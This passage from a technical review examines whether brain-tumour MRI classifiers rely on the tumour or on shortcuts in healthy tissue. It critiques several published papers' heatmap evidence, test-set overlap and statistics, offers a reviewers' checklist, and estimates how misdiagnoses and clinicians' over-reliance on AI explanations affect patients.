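Another option is to penalise only the relevance outside the brain. This is closer to what Bassi and colleagues did, since their masks covered the whole lungs, not just the diseased parts. It would discourage the classifier from using borders, labels and the scalp, but still let it use swelling and most landmarks. The classifier could also still use healthy brain to work out the height of the slice, so bias from slice selection still has to be fixed in the data.

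The best way to choose between a tight mask, a widened one and a whole-brain one is to train a version of the classifier with each and test all three on patients from another hospital. If the wider masks improve accuracy there, the surrounding tissue probably contains evidence about the tumour. If they help only on patients from the original hospitals, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut.

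## Judging a published claim that the problem is fixed

Iftikhar and colleagues trained a classifier, found that some of its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the tumour, removed part of the network, and reported that the new version based its answers on the tumour. Their remedy needs no tumour outlines, no new data and no change to the training loss. If it works, it takes less work than cropping, segmenting or penalising relevance outside the tumour. The paper contains enough detail to check much of the claim without rerunning the experiments.

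### The method and its results

The researchers used the 7,023-image Kaggle set, with 5,618 images for training, 702 for validation and 702 for testing. They cropped each image to the head, which removes wide black borders as a clue to the class. They first trained the plain CNN, which has six convolutional layers of 8 to 256 filters. They then made Grad-CAM maps for every layer and averaged each layer's map to get its importance score. Finally, they removed the layers that contributed least and retrained the smaller network.

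The rule for removing layers doesn't work as written. The paper sets the threshold at the lowest of the layers' average scores and removes only layers that score below it, so the rule would remove none. The researchers may have removed the lowest-scoring layer itself, but the paper doesn't name the layers they removed, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess.

The average of a Grad-CAM map is also a doubtful measure of a layer's importance. The paper calls the maps normalised but doesn't explain how. If the software scaled each map to a peak of 1, as is common, the average mostly reflects how spread out the map is. A map with a value of 1 over 2% of the image and 0 elsewhere averages 0.02, while a map with values of 0.3 over 40% of the image averages at least 0.12. Removing the lowest-scoring layer could then remove the one with the most focused map. Without that scaling, the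 average would tend to be higher for later layers because their maps are smaller. A 7 by 7 map divides its influence on the class score among 49 positions, while a 224 by 224 map divides it among 50,176.

| | First network | Revised network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first dataset | 98.95% | 99.21% |
| Accuracy on the second dataset | 93.33% | 94.72% |
| Training | 24 epochs in 86 seconds | 40 epochs in 135 seconds |
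| Time to classify one image | 10 ms | 11 ms |

The revised network has fewer layers, but it took slightly longer to classify an image.

### Whether the accuracy improved

On 702 test images, a gain of 0.26 percentage points is about two images. McNemar's test, the usual way to compare two classifiers on the same images, uses only the images that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. In the best case for the revised network, it corrected two errors and made no new ones. If the networks were equally good, each of those two disagreements would be equally likely to favour either network, so both would favour the same one half the time (p = 0.5). Getting p below 0.05 would take at least six corrections, even with no new errors, and the first network made only about seven errors in total.

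The gain on the second dataset looks more solid. If the researchers tested all 3,264 images, the 1.39-point gain is about 45 images. McNemar's test would then give a p-value below 0.05 even if the two networks had no errors in common, assuming the images are independent.

But the percentages don't fit a test set of that size. The possible accuracies closest to 93.33% are 93.32% and 93.35%, and those closest to 94.72% are 94.70% and 94.73%. The smallest test set that gives both reported figures has 360 images, with 336 and 341 correct. The gain would then be five images, and p would be at least 0.06. The accuracies for the first dataset don't correspond to whole numbers of images out of 702 either. They could be averages of several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

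The revised network also trained for longer than the first (40 epochs rather than 24), which might account for some of the gain. Iftikhar and colleagues report that the revised network was ahead on the validation images throughout training, which counts against this explanation. The lead could still be luck, because a network's accuracy also varies with its random starting weights and the order of the training images.

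This variation can be larger than the gain. Veneri (2026), in *Interpretable four-class brain tumor MRI classification using a fine-tuned ResNet50*, trained the same network three times on the same Kaggle collection, after removing exact duplicates. The average accuracy was 96.67%, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than twice the 0.26-point gain. *BrainFusionNet* (Chidambaram and Venugopal, 2026) reports a much smaller standard deviation for its network, 0.04 points over five runs. Training both versions of the Iftikhar network several times, for 40 epochs each, would show which figure is closer to its own variation. Training a third version with a randomly chosen layer removed would show whether Grad-CAM's choice of layer mattered.

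Iftikhar and colleagues say they ran no statistical tests because they wanted to establish that the model captures tumour regions, and such tests "primarily measure overall accuracy". But a test can compare any measurement, including the tumour share, the proportion of relevance that falls on the tumour. They could have calculated each slice's tumour share under both networks and tested whether the average difference was above zero. Their explanation is a good reason to measure where the relevance falls, but the paper doesn't report a tumour share for either network.

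### Whether the second dataset was new to the network

The paper calls the second dataset NeuroMRI and describes it as unseen. Its class counts match those of the 3,264-image Kaggle set, except that the numbers of gliomas and meningiomas are swapped, so the two are almost certainly the same collection.

Vangala and colleagues found 82.9% of that collection in the merged set. If the same share applies here, and a random 80% of the merged set went into training, about two-thirds of the "unseen" images had a copy in the training data. The exact share is uncertain because Vangala's team probably used a later release.

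With that much overlap, 94.72% is lower than one might expect, possibly because of the gliomas. The compiler of the merged set replaced them, so they are the images most likely to be new to the network, and some may have the wrong label. Accuracy for each class would show whether the errors were concentrated among the gliomas, but the paper gives only overall figures. Whatever the reason, this test is weak evidence of how the network would perform on patients from another hospital.

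### Whether the revised network relies more on the tumour

The evidence that the remedy worked comes from heatmaps. Iftikhar and colleagues report that the first network's heatmaps showed dispersed attention in meningiomas, at times highlighted the surrounding brain instead of the tumour in gliomas, and frequently highlighted adjacent structures in pituitary cases. They report that the revised network's heatmaps accurately captured the tumour regions in all three classes. They don't say how many heatmaps they examined or how many highlighted the tumour, so "at times" and "frequently" could mean a few slices or hundreds.

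The researchers also judged similar results differently. They counted it as an error when the first network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the structures next to a pituitary tumour. When SHAP highlighted the sellar region "and adjacent structures" for the final model, they called this correct and crucial for distinguishing pituitary tumours. Either view is defensible, since a tumour's surroundings can be good evidence of its type, but they needed to choose one before comparing the networks.

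Nothing in the training directly steered the revised network towards the tumour. Iftikhar and colleagues write that Grad-CAM guided the model to prioritise relevant features during training, but they used it only to choose which layers to remove. They retrained the network with ordinary cross-entropy, which has no term for the tumour share. Removing a layer could still change what the network learns, for instance by limiting how much of the head each filter in the later layers covers, and this could reduce or increase its reliance on normal tissue.

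Removing a layer can also change the heatmap directly. The first network's last convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 map, so each cell covers roughly 3 cm of the head. If the researchers removed a pooling step (which halves the map's width and height) along with a convolutional layer, the last map would have 14 by 14 cells, each half as wide. The highlighted area could then fit a tumour more closely even if the network still used the same tissue.

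The first network reached 98.95% accuracy, although its heatmaps strayed from the tumour. It may have used a real shortcut in the healthy tissue, as Iftikhar and colleagues assume. Or it may have used the tumour and the heatmaps were misleading, which is quite possible for a pituitary tumour much smaller than a Grad-CAM cell. In that case, there may have been no fault to fix.

Hiding the tumour and running both networks again would help to decide between them:

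| Explanation | First network with the tumour hidden | Revised network with the tumour hidden |
|---|---|---|
| It used a shortcut, and the revision removed it | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls |
| It used a shortcut, and the revision did not remove it | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
| It used the tumour, and the heatmap was misleading | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

The researchers could have run this test on the Figshare slices in their data, after matching them to the originals to get the tumour masks. Without such a test, the paper shows that two similar networks had similar accuracies and that some of their heatmaps looked different. It doesn't establish that the revised network relies more on the tumour.

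### Conclusions drawn from a few heatmaps

Many papers also infer from heatmaps that a classifier relies on the tumour, usually showing only a few examples. This is weak evidence partly because the examples can be hand-picked. If only 5% of a classifier's heatmaps fell on the tumour, a test set with 300 slices of each tumour type would still contain about 15 good examples of each, more than enough to fill a figure.

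Random selection would help, but a small sample can still mislead. If nine randomly chosen heatmaps all fall on the tumour, the true proportion of heatmaps that do so could be as low as 72% (at 95% confidence). If 60 randomly chosen heatmaps all fall on the tumour, the lower limit rises to 95%. Neither calculation applies when authors pick "representative" examples by eye.

Showing heatmaps only for correctly classified images narrows the evidence further. Alkharaan, Alobaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classification and Segmentation in MR Images*, trained a classifier that got 997 of 1,000 BRISC test images right. They showed Grad-CAM heatmaps for samples from each class, all correctly classified, and inferred that the model had learned "meaningful tumor-related visual patterns". They could also have shown heatmaps for all three errors.

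Alkharaan and colleagues could also have measured how much of the classifier's heatmaps fell on the tumour. They had BRISC's tumour masks and used them to train a separate segmentation network, but they did not report how much the masks and heatmaps overlapped. They acknowledge that Grad-CAM does not locate tumours precisely and that their results come from a single run.

*Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Learning for MRI Brain Tumor Classification* (Das and Singh, 2025) gives a similarly favourable reading of heatmaps from a less accurate classifier. The network compares each scan with the average features of five labelled examples per class, and was 85% accurate. Das and Singh showed heatmaps for three scans from each of the four classes and wrote that the network focuses on core tumour regions, "consistent with expert annotations". However, they describe inspecting the maps by eye and give no overlap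 score. The confusion matrix for one version of the network includes 64 gliomas labelled as meningiomas. Heatmaps of those errors might have shown whether the network was responding to the wrong tissue or had found the tumour and misjudged its type.

Sometimes the heatmaps come from a different model. Srinivas and Parvathi (2026), in *Explainable AI-driven MRI-based brain tumor classification*, compared 17 networks and recommended one with four convolutional layers, which was 95.86% accurate. They write that Grad-CAM ensured this network's layers focused on tumours rather than background artefacts. But their four example explanations come from four other networks: two of their own less accurate designs, plus VGG19 and a DenseNet. The VGG19 heatmap averages the network's early blocks, so it would probably highlight a bright glioma whatever part of the image the network used to classify it.

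Srinivas and Parvathi also report unfavourable results. The LIME map for a meningioma also highlighted areas along the edge of the brain, which they say might be artefacts. In misclassified scans, they found that LIME often assigned importance to areas outside the tumour, and they concluded that some of the pretrained networks relied too heavily on other structures. Including these failures is more informative than reporting successes alone, though they don't say how often the failures occurred.

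High accuracy on a second dataset can make a classifier's heatmaps seem more convincing than they are. In *Global–local feature fusion*, Pant, Pramanik and colleagues (2026) combined four networks and reported about 99.4% accuracy on Kaggle images and up to 100% on 591 images from an "independent" Figshare dataset. They concluded that heatmaps indicated "tumor-focused decision-making". But they describe the Figshare dataset as 2,870 slices in four classes, including healthy brains, whereas the original has 3,064 slices and no healthy brains. Theirs must be a different collection, and they would need to check it for copies of the Kaggle training images before calling it independent.

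### One paper that measured the overlap

Chidambaram and Venugopal's network, BrainFusionNet, misclassified three of 1,600 Kaggle test images. They concluded from twelve example heatmaps that it relies on anatomy and "not on artefacts of the dataset". They then went further than most by comparing its Grad-CAM maps with the tumour masks in BraTS, and reported an average IoU of 0.6994, far higher than most results for Grad-CAM on brain tumours.

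The paper says this average covers 400 glioma slices, but it also lists four example slices with IoUs of 0.6548, 0.7591, 0.6486 and 0.7352, and their average, 0.6994, matches the reported one. The reported averages for the share of the highlighted area inside the tumour (74.81%) and the share of the tumour covered (92.81%) also match the averages of those four slices to the last digit. These matches would be very unlikely if the scores covered 400 slices, so the scores may describe only the four examples, all of them high-grade gliomas. The researchers could not measure overlap for meningiomas or pituitary tumours because BraTS 2020 has neither, but they still conclude that the heatmaps confirm the correct regions "for each tumour type".

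Their Kaggle accuracy should also be treated with caution. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* examined version 2 of the dataset, apparently the release they used, and found that 79% of its test images have a copy in the training set, usually mirrored or rotated. When that study kept each patient's images together, the accuracy of fine-tuned networks fell by 3.3 to 3.6 points. BrainFusionNet beat the strongest network in its comparison by about 1 point. Chidambaram and Venugopal found this lead statistically significant with McNemar tests, but these tests can't correct for copied images or show what the network relied on.

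Their best evidence is another experiment, which is more informative than the twelve heatmaps about what the network can do without a shortcut. Without retraining, BrainFusionNet separated 400 BraTS slices containing glioma from 400 tumour-free slices with 98.25% accuracy. Both groups came from the same patients' skull-stripped scans, so the network could not have relied on differences between hospitals or on the skull. It could still have used how high in the head each slice was taken.

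### A paper that shows its failures

Veneri used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients at each position instead of averaging them. One figure shows a heatmap that matches a glioma, and another shows a meningioma heatmap that spreads into the surrounding tissue. A third shows a false alarm in which the map highlights the fluid-filled gap between the two halves of the brain. In a fourth, the network confidently predicts glioma, but the map highlights nothing at the tumour.

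Veneri also examines the four or five errors on healthy slices in each run. In most of these, the heatmap was diffuse and matched no particular structure. Veneri warns that a heatmap can look plausible even when the network relies on texture, contrast or background, and states that the study did not test the network on outside patients or measure the heatmaps' overlap with tumour masks. In the abstract, Veneri says only that the highlighted regions "generally corresponded to tumor locations", which is about as much as inspection by eye can support.

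Some of the paper's interpretations are still too confident. Veneri attributes the diffuse maps to a limitation of the heatmap method rather than to a bias in the network. Iftikhar and colleagues assumed the opposite about their stray heatmaps, and neither paper tested its assumption by hiding part of the image. Veneri also says that overlap scores were impossible because there were no masks, but the paper notes that the Kaggle set includes Figshare images, whose originals come with masks.

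### A checklist for readers and reviewers

1. **Selection.** Check how the authors chose the heatmaps. Ask for a random sample from every class, plus all the errors if there are few enough to show.
2. **Model.** Make sure the heatmaps come from the model that the paper recommends, and that both versions use the same method, layer and colour scale.
3. **Measurement.** Look for the tumour share in each class before and after the change, together with the tumour's share of the brain's area. If the paper measured only gliomas, its conclusion should cover only gliomas.
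4. **Removal.** Ask what happened to each version's accuracy when the authors hid the tumour, and when they hid everything else.
5. **Mechanism.** Find the step that is supposed to make the model use the tumour. If the data and the loss are unchanged, ask why retraining would have that effect.
6. **Fair comparison.** Check that both versions had the same data and number of epochs, and that the authors trained each several times.
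7. **Arithmetic.** Convert percentages into numbers of images. If the result isn't close to a whole number, ask about the size of the test set. If the gain is only a few images, ask for a paired test.
8. **Independence.** Compare the class counts of the "unseen" dataset with those of the public collections, then search for copies of its images in the training data, including mirrored and rotated ones.

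## Estimating the risk of wrong diagnoses

A classifier that relies on normal tissue can still give the right answer, so a hospital can't tell from this fault alone how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis. That number depends on how often relying on normal tissue gives the wrong answer in the hospital's patients, how many of them have tumours, and whether a doctor notices the mistake.

### From wrong evidence to wrong treatment

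If a classifier has learned to recognise "no tumour" by the blur in its healthy training scans, it will miss tumours at a new hospital where all the scans are slightly blurred and raise false alarms at one where they are all sharp. A classifier that treats eye sockets as a sign of a pituitary tumour could mistake a glioma level with the eye sockets for one.

If the classifier misses a tumour, it can go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the hospital uses the classifier to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. The harm depends on the type of tumour. Half of patients with glioblastoma die within about 15 months even with surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy, so a delay of weeks matters. A growing pituitary tumour can damage sight, but a small meningioma may cause no trouble for years.

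A false alarm usually leads to a second look. The patient may have an anxious wait and another scan, which may delay other patients' scans. A false alarm becomes dangerous if nobody corrects it before a biopsy, which carries a risk of bleeding in the brain.

Misidentifying the type of tumour can lead to the wrong treatment. Surgeons usually remove as much of a glioblastoma as they safely can, whereas many small meningiomas need only repeat scans, and some pituitary tumours shrink with tablets. If the tumour is a metastasis, meaning it has spread from a cancer elsewhere, doctors look for the original cancer. The usual four-class classifier has no class for metastases, so it misdiagnoses every patient who has one, whatever evidence it uses.

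Examining tumour tissue can correct a misclassified tumour type before treatment begins. *Modality-level attribution and redundancy-aware radiomics for MRI-based differentiation of melanoma and NSCLC*, a study of brain metastases, calls tissue examination the gold standard and recommends imaging models only as an adjunct. But if a doctor accepts the label "meningioma" for a small glioma and decides to wait, there may be no biopsy to reveal the error.

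### Two invented examples

A hypothetical dataset has equal numbers of tumour and healthy slices. Most healthy slices have a wide black border and most tumour slices don't. Overall, the border matches the label in 95% of slices. A classifier that uses only the border will be 95% accurate, including on a random test split.

At another hospital, border width has nothing to do with disease. If a share $b$ of the slices there have a narrow border, the classifier calls that share of both groups "tumour". With equal numbers of tumour and healthy slices, its accuracy is

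$$\tfrac{1}{2}b+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)=50\%$$

whatever the value of $b$. The value does affect which errors it makes. If half the borders are narrow, it misses half the tumours and raises false alarms for half the healthy slices. If every border is wide, it misses every tumour and raises no false alarms.

A real classifier is more likely to use the clue only some of the time. Suppose it uses the border for 40% of slices and the tumour for the rest, which it classifies with 96% accuracy. It scores 95.6% at its home hospital and 77.6% at the other hospital. A classifier that always used the tumour would score 96% at the home hospital, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from their scores there.

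The second example involves no shortcut. A test has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 95% of tumours, and 95% specificity, meaning that it clears 95% of people without one. The share of its alarms that are right also depends on the prevalence, $\pi$, which is the proportion of patients who have a tumour:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 10,000 patients, this gives:

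| Patients with a tumour | Tumours found | Tumours missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |

At 1% prevalence, five out of six positive results are false, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. About 72% of the 7,023 images in the Kaggle set show a tumour, so the proportion of positive results that are correct on that set is a poor guide to the proportion in a clinic where most patients have no tumour.

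The two problems can also combine. If the border-reading classifier screened 10,000 patients, 1% of whom had tumours, and half the scans had narrow borders, it would find 50 of the 100 tumours and raise 4,950 false alarms. Only 1% of its alarms would be right, the same rate as choosing patients at random.

### Tests on images from elsewhere

Asare also tested the six networks from the heatmap comparison on BDNeuro-MRI, the dataset said to come from one hospital in Bangladesh. But 4,266 of its 5,941 images (71.8%) were near-duplicates of images in the merged Kaggle set, which the networks had trained on, so Asare removed them and used the other 1,675. The duplicates also cast serious doubt on the dataset's stated origin.

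| Network | Accuracy, Kaggle test images | Accuracy, outside images | Outside tumour images called "no tumour" | Outside healthy images called a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 95.3% | 95.0% | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 95.0% | 93.1% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.6% | 93.0% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2-L | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Swin-V2-S | 94.5% | 86.0% | 13.2% | 0% |
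| MedSigLIP-448 | 95.4% | 77.6% | 22.3% | 0% |

After correction for multiple tests, none of the 15 differences between pairs of networks was statistically significant on the Kaggle images, but 12 were on the outside images. A developer who chose the network with the best validation accuracy would have picked MedSigLIP-448, which did worst on the outside images.

Most of MedSigLIP-448's errors were missed tumours, the most dangerous kind. It called about 324 of the 1,453 external tumour images (22%) "no tumour", compared with about 2% of internal tumour images. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had a tumour and each contributed one image, it would miss about 22 tumours instead of 2. Its confidence was little help in spotting errors, because it differed from its accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

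By the same calculation, ViT-L/16 would miss about one tumour per 1,000 patients but raise about 65 false alarms. The false-alarm figure is uncertain because it comes from only 222 healthy images. Which network is safer depends on how the hospital uses the results, so it can't be judged from overall accuracy alone.

Even this test may be too easy, because the outside dataset overlaps so much with the Kaggle set that it may well contain other slices from the same patients. ViT-L/16 scored higher on the outside images than the 91.7% it scored on the 773 Kaggle test images without a near-duplicate or known patient in the training data.

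*PhyDCM* (2026) reports an external test in which accuracy fell from 95.67% to 77.75% on gliomas, but by less than two points on meningiomas and pituitary tumours. However, the "external" images came from the merged Kaggle set, which had also supplied some of the images for the first test, so it is hard to attribute the fall to new patients. The vestibular schwannoma network discussed earlier had a cleaner test, on patients from another country, and lost less than five points.

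There is more evidence on related tasks. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 39 studies with 11,558 patients. The models had to tell glioblastoma from metastasis using radiomics, which turns a tumour's brightness, shape and texture into numbers. Their pooled sensitivity was 88.9% in internal tests and 83.8% in external tests, and their specificity was 83.0% and 80.7%. When the models also had to consider lymphoma, they recognised only 70.6% of metastases.

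The pooled figures for internal and external tests may come from different studies, in which case the gap doesn't measure how much any one model's performance dropped. Radiomics also usually starts from an outline of the tumour, so reliance on normal tissue is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

*Diagnostic performance of deep learning for predicting glioma isocitrate dehydrogenase and 1p/19q*, a meta-analysis on genetic changes in gliomas, found a similar gap for IDH mutations, with an AUC of 0.93 in internal validation and 0.88 in test groups. The spread between studies matters more to a hospital than the average. The 95% prediction interval for specificity, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 55% to 96%.

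Published results may also be better than typical ones. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites a median quality score of 31% across 1,574 radiomics publications, along with evidence that the field favours positive results.

Average accuracy can hide a serious failure, as an example from Alzheimer's disease shows. *HybridDualPathNet* (2026) reports that one network was 91.2% accurate on Kaggle-style scans but 59.2% accurate on those from ADNI, a large research collection. On the ADNI scans, it recognised 97.5% of the Alzheimer's slices but labelled about 60% of the healthy ones as diseased. Its accuracy on the two sources combined would be about 73%, which hides both the poor performance on ADNI and the many false alarms.

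### Why accuracy drops

A shortcut is one of several possible causes of a drop in accuracy at a new hospital. Another is that the home score was too high. In Asare's study, limiting the Kaggle test to the 773 cleaner images lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.2 points, before any test on outside data. A classifier that loses four points at a new hospital may therefore have performed no worse there than it would have on new patients at home. Even the original Figshare data don't show how much of such a gap comes from recognising patients and how much from recognising scanners, because the files don't record the hospital for each image, as Li and Oluwadare point out.

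Labels can differ between datasets too. Asare's networks scored 98% to 99.7% on Kaggle test images traced to Figshare but 80% to 85% on those traced to the 3,264-image set. The compiler of the merged set had already distrusted the glioma labels in the 3,264-image set. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor* (2026) notes that the merged set's sources do not publish who labelled the images or how. When a dataset has wrong labels, a classifier's correct answers can be counted as errors.

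Scanners and imaging protocols also affect accuracy, even for a network trained with tumour outlines. In *Post-Operative Glioma Segmentation via Loss Stabilization, Normalization and Subspace Attention*, Crisan and Borza (2026) used 100 scans from outside the training data to test networks that outline gliomas after surgery. The Dice score for the whole lesion fell by about 7 points with their baseline network and by 14.7 points with a version trained with a different loss.

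The patients may differ as well. The test is harder for any classifier at a hospital that sees more small or unusual tumours. It is also harder at a hospital that supplies whole scans instead of hand-picked slices, if the classifier depended on the selection bias that Wallis and Buvat reported.

The cause of a drop in accuracy is hard to identify. MedSigLIP-448's accuracy fell by almost 18 points, but its average AUC only fell from 0.985 to 0.981. It still ranked the images well, so misplaced cut-offs between the classes caused much of the loss. New cut-offs, set using some local images and tested on others, might recover much of it.

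This doesn't rule out a shortcut. If the new scans all had some trace that the network associated with healthy Kaggle images, that trace would push every image towards "no tumour" without changing their order much. Asare suspects that this network's features carry more information about an image's source, because a simple model could use them to tell Figshare tumours from those in the 3,264-image set with 86.4% accuracy. Accuracy for the other five networks ranged from 82.3% to 84.8%, so the difference is small, and Asare describes the explanation as unproven.

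A developer can repeat the removal tests on the outside images to find out whether a shortcut caused a drop. If hiding the healthy tissue corrects many of the errors, a shortcut is the more likely explanation. A radiologist should also review the labels of the images the classifier got wrong.

A small drop in performance, or none, doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on a shortcut. If the second dataset's healthy scans also came from a separate source, or if radiologists also chose its slices, the same shortcut could work there.

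### How explanations affect doctors' decisions

A doctor who sees a heatmap highlighting the skull might reject a wrong diagnosis. But a heatmap can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, and studies with doctors have found both helpful and harmful effects.

In the largest study discussed here, the task was to detect bleeding on brain CT scans, not tumours on MRI. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, recruited 125 participants from 10 countries. Each reviewed the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, describes the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less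 experienced clinicians, and the AI was wrong in 20% of cases.

Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A doctor who was right 80% of the time without AI would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. The advice did not make reading significantly faster.

Some participants followed the AI when it was wrong, but Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more damage overall. This is partly because an AI that is right in 40 cases and wrong in 10 gives doctors four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. The balance could reverse at a hospital where the AI is wrong more often. The abstract and Yesil's summary don't report accuracy separately for the cases with wrong advice, so they don't show how much the annotations misled participants.

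*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, so almost all of the gain came from the prediction. The review also reports that 31% of the decision changes prompted by explanations were incorrect.

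Across the 51 studies, Ud Din and colleagues found that heatmaps and similar explanations more often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or recognisable medical concepts did better in several studies, though the reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile".

Wrong advice can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy even without a heatmap. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect may differ in size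 in hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose the error rate.

Two recent studies suggest that AI explanations can increase the risk of a wrong diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. They often followed the AI when it was wrong, though six readers are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) covers research in *Nature Medicine* in which clinicians resisted wrong advice best when they saw only the prediction. Seeing an explanation before forming their own opinion made them rely on the AI more. The researchers suggest asking doctors to make a first diagnosis before they see the AI's answer.

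These results fit together if explanations make doctors more willing to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. The effect on patients then depends on how often it is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of tumours that the classifier calls healthy, $w$ the share that doctors miss after this false reassurance, and $c$ the share they miss after a correct alarm. The total share missed is

$$m=e\,w+(1-e)\,c$$

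In this invented example, doctors working alone miss 7% of tumours. When they see the classifier's prediction, they miss 3% of the tumours it detects and 30% of those it misses. Adding a heatmap makes the classifier more persuasive, so these figures become 2% and 40%. The two columns use classifier miss rates close to those of MedSigLIP-448 on the Kaggle and outside images.

| | Tumours missed if the classifier misses 2% | Tumours missed if the classifier misses 22% |
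|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Doctor with prediction | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| Doctor with prediction and heatmap | 2.8% | 10.4% |

The heatmap helps in the first hospital and does harm in the second, although the doctors behave the same way in both. With these figures, the prediction alone stops being useful once the classifier misses about 15% of tumours. The calculation leaves out false alarms and assumes that the classifier misses easy and difficult tumours equally often. A hospital would need to measure $w$ and $c$ with its own doctors, using cases that include wrong predictions.

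None of these experiments tested what happens when a classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A doctor who sees the label "meningioma" with a heatmap that highlights healthy brain tissue might reject a correct diagnosis, or might learn to ignore heatmaps.

### Clinical use and documented harm

Hospitals already use AI on some brain scans. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian's *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes tools that detect bleeding as increasingly part of radiologists' work. But one such tool improved neither radiologists' accuracy nor their reporting time in a study by Savage and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* Radiologists working without the tool were better at finding bleeds than the tool was on its own.

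Those tools do a different job from a classifier that names the tumour in a single MRI slice. The research discussed here does not establish whether any hospital uses such a classifier in patient care, whether regulators in the United States or Europe have authorised one, or whether one has harmed a patient. The experiments used stored images and did not follow anyone's treatment, so they could measure wrong answers but not injuries. Asare states that the comparison of six networks "does not identify a model ready for clinical use" and calls for trials with complete scans from patients at several hospitals.

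A hospital checking a particular product can start with the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of AI-enabled medical devices and, in Europe, the manufacturer's certificate. The authorised purpose matters more than the product's name, since authorisation to measure a tumour or flag bleeding does not cover identifying a tumour's type. Software that is not on the list may still be in use, because a hospital may be running its own model or taking part in research.

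Harm from a shortcut would be hard to recognise from an incident report, which might record that the software missed a tumour but not that it had relied on the skull. Investigators could test for this by hiding parts of the image and running the classifier again, but only if the hospital had kept the original scan, the software version and the output.
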